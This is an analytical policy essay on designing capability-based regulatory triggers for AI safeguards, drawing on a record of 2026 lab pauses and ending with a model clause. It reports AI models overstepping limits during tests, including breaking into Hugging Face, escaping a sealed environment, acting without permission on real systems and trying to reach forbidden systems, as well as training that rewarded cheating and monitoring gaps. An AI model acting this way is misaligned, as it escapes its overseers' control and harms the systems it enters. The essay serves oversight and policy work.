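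We can't tell from the record whether Competent AGI has been reached, because the answer depends on which tasks are on the list. We can't determine the speed of the index either, because METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration varies with the method. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models.

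The index trigger of 150 is the easiest to test, because GPT-5 met it on 7 August 2025. Anthropic had protected Claude Opus 4 against biological misuse 11 weeks earlier, and OpenAI had applied its High safeguards in biology three weeks earlier. A regulator that waited for the index would have ordered safeguards that both companies already had. For hacking, the trigger would have given a useful 26 weeks' notice before OpenAI first treated a model as High, and it would have come almost 13 months before Astra reached Critical.

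Whether 13 months is too long depends on what the rule required. Suppose it required the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company that spent $10 billion a year on computing power for that work would have spent about $2.2 billion on monitoring over the 13 months, before any model reached Critical. The spending might have been worthwhile, since OpenAI was not monitoring all of its training and testing when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

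However, nobody could have written this trigger in advance. Epoch AI fixed its scale by setting GPT-5 at 150, so the threshold did not exist before GPT-5 did. A drafter in 2024 would have had to choose another number on another scale, and the choice would have been hard even with perfect foresight, because the three dangers arrived over 15 months. If the index rose steadily at 15 points a year, a regulator that wanted 26 weeks' notice of the biology safeguards would have needed a trigger of about 139, which would also have given it 63 weeks' notice of High in hacking and 93 weeks' notice of Critical.

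A public score can also come late. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. METR attributes the company's acceleration to models like these, and a regulator watching only public leaderboards would not have seen them. The rule would also have to specify whom it binds. If GPT-5's score bound only OpenAI, Anthropic could have delayed compliance until its own model reached 150.

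### What set off the pauses of 2026

The pauses and delays of 2026 are another test, since they show what made companies give up time in a close race.

| When | What the company did | Its stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month | It could not fix flawed environments as fast as they appeared |
| July and August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might reach Critical |
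| August | OpenAI stopped work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | It could not rule out Critical |
| August | Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and riskier training for several weeks | Claude models had acted without permission on real systems during tests |
| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
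| Autumn | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | It needed more time to meet its safety standards |
| November | Anthropic moved its next pretraining run to January | A higher standard of safety |

The training in the July and August rows was reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the April freeze to tasks that rewarded cheating and to runs that had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which could teach it to hide what it was thinking. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using. No capability threshold would have revealed these faults in the company's own process.

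Incidents led to most of the summer's pauses and restrictions. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to reveal a pause over rogue agents. Incidents also led to OpenAI's September pause, although the company's own account mentions only safety and security work. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links that pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Only the Astra restrictions followed directly from a domain-specific threshold.

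The incidents also prompted the later promises. Anthropic wrote in August that the incidents had increased discussion of "pacing the frontier", and some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter asking for more coordination. In November OpenAI gave competition as another reason for shared standards, because it had paused at a real cost without knowing whether other companies were following similar rules.

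Anthropic's November delay comes closest to being a response to general capability. Amodei said it was not due to any specific incident, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that everything is happening faster and that AI is passing human ability in one domain after another, which is an argument about AI in general. But he did not name a capability level that had been reached, and Anthropic had not promised to delay at any particular level. He announced the delay a few weeks after METR reported that the company's pace had doubled, so that finding may have influenced him too.

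No company said it had paused because AI had become AGI, passed a certain score or matched a remote worker, but no company had a policy requiring a pause for any of those reasons. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did start using a general capability level to decide which models to monitor. It now requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models "of Sol capability or higher", but does not explain how it decides whether a model is as capable as Sol. It added stricter monitoring for Astra because of a specific danger, the model's hacking ability.

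### Three ways to build the rule

A general milestone alone would have failed on biology, unless its drafters had set it so low that it was useless for anything else. Its advantage is that it can trigger broad safeguards. One that began with GPT-5, such as monitoring every agent inside the company, could have caught the Hugging Face break-in even if nobody had predicted it.

Domain-specific thresholds did better on biology and hacking, where companies tightened their safeguards because of them. They failed in July for two reasons. OpenAI had not yet rated any model above High in hacking, so the break-in came before any model had met the Critical threshold. The safeguards for High also did not cover the test in which it happened. OpenAI believes the protections on its released products would have prevented the break-in, but they were off during the test. Anthropic found a similar gap, since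 it had paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

A third design uses a general score to start a review, and domain-specific thresholds to set the safeguards. The general score then only has to trigger reviews often enough, without predicting when each danger will arrive. If a review began each time the best score rose by five points, and scores rose steadily by 15 points a year, reviews would have started in about April, August and December 2025, and in April and August 2026. The first would have come a month before Anthropic's biology safeguards, the third two months before High in hacking, and the fourth three months before the Hugging Face break-in.

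OpenAI's November proposal is close to this design. It would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass successive capability thresholds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposal builds on a 22 November essay in which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of progress. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations to set the thresholds. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI finds that more capable models are harder to monitor.

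Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Here *N* is the number of pieces, and each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a lower number is better. Perplexity takes little computation and is hard to saturate, but it has serious weaknesses as a legal trigger. According to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

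Perplexity scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, partly because laboratories split text into pieces differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a one-in-four chance. If one laboratory treats the word as a single piece, the perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into two pieces, each with a one-in-two chance, the perplexity is 2, though the models predicted the word equally well. A shared standard would have to measure perplexity per character or per word, on the same hidden text. OpenAI's proposal also gives no value for the first threshold, so nobody can test it against the record.

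### A model clause, and how it could fail

A short clause for the third design might include a schedule of thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research and acting outside authorised limits, with safeguards listed beside each.

1. A developer must notify the regulator within seven days when any of its models, released or not, scores five points more than its last reviewed model on the named version of the index. It must also do so if six months have passed since its last review, or if one of its models enters a computer system without permission.
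2. An independent tester must examine the model within 60 days for every ability in the schedule, with its safety filters off.
3. Until the tester reports, the developer may not release the model or use it to develop other models.
4. If the tester cannot rule out that the model has reached a threshold, the developer must apply the safeguards listed beside it during training, testing and internal use, as well as after release.
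5. If the tester finds a serious danger that the schedule omits, the developer must protect the model's weights from theft and delay its release until the regulator decides what else to require.

The third paragraph resembles Amodei's proposal for legislation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* describes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day version. The fifth paragraph remains as broad as a general milestone.

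The clause could still fail during the test. The summer's incidents happened during hacking evaluations, when developers had deliberately reduced the safeguards to see what the models could do. In three of the incidents Anthropic reported, the model's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access. OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment by exploiting an unknown flaw, so a rule requiring only a sealed environment would not have stopped them. Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the environment first, under close supervision and without internet access. It also asks them to confirm that each challenge has a solution, since an agent given an impossible task tends to look for a way around it.

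A tester could also miss the danger. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models showed. General ability would also have been a poor guide. In OpenAI's tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to reach forbidden systems 56 per cent of the time, while the more capable Astra never did. OpenAI designed the tests after the incident and had trained Astra to respect such limits, so the result doesn't show that Astra would behave as well elsewhere. A tester who saw only a clean result might approve a model that misbehaves in a situation nobody had simulated.

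Reviews might also be too slow. METR spent 11 weeks on one question at one company. At 15 points a year, a five-point gain takes about 17 weeks, long enough for such a review. At twice that pace, it takes less than nine weeks, so the next review would start before an 11-week review had finished. The 60-day limit would force the tester to work faster than METR did and examine four dangers instead of one. The regulator could wait for larger gains before each review, but the models would then change more between reviews.

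Developers would press to shorten the hold. Amodei calls even a six-week delay substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that faced a 60-day hold while its rivals did not might split an improvement into several smaller models, each less than five points above the last. The clause prevents this by measuring each new model against the last reviewed one. But a company could still leave its newest model untested until it was ready to sell it, unless the regulator could inspect and score unreleased models itself.

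The phrase "cannot rule out" might eventually apply to every leading model. Anthropic is already in that position on biology. If the same happened with hacking and automated research, every new model would need every safeguard in the schedule, whatever the review found. The regulator could then make those safeguards permanent for leading developers and reserve its testers for dangers they can still rule out.
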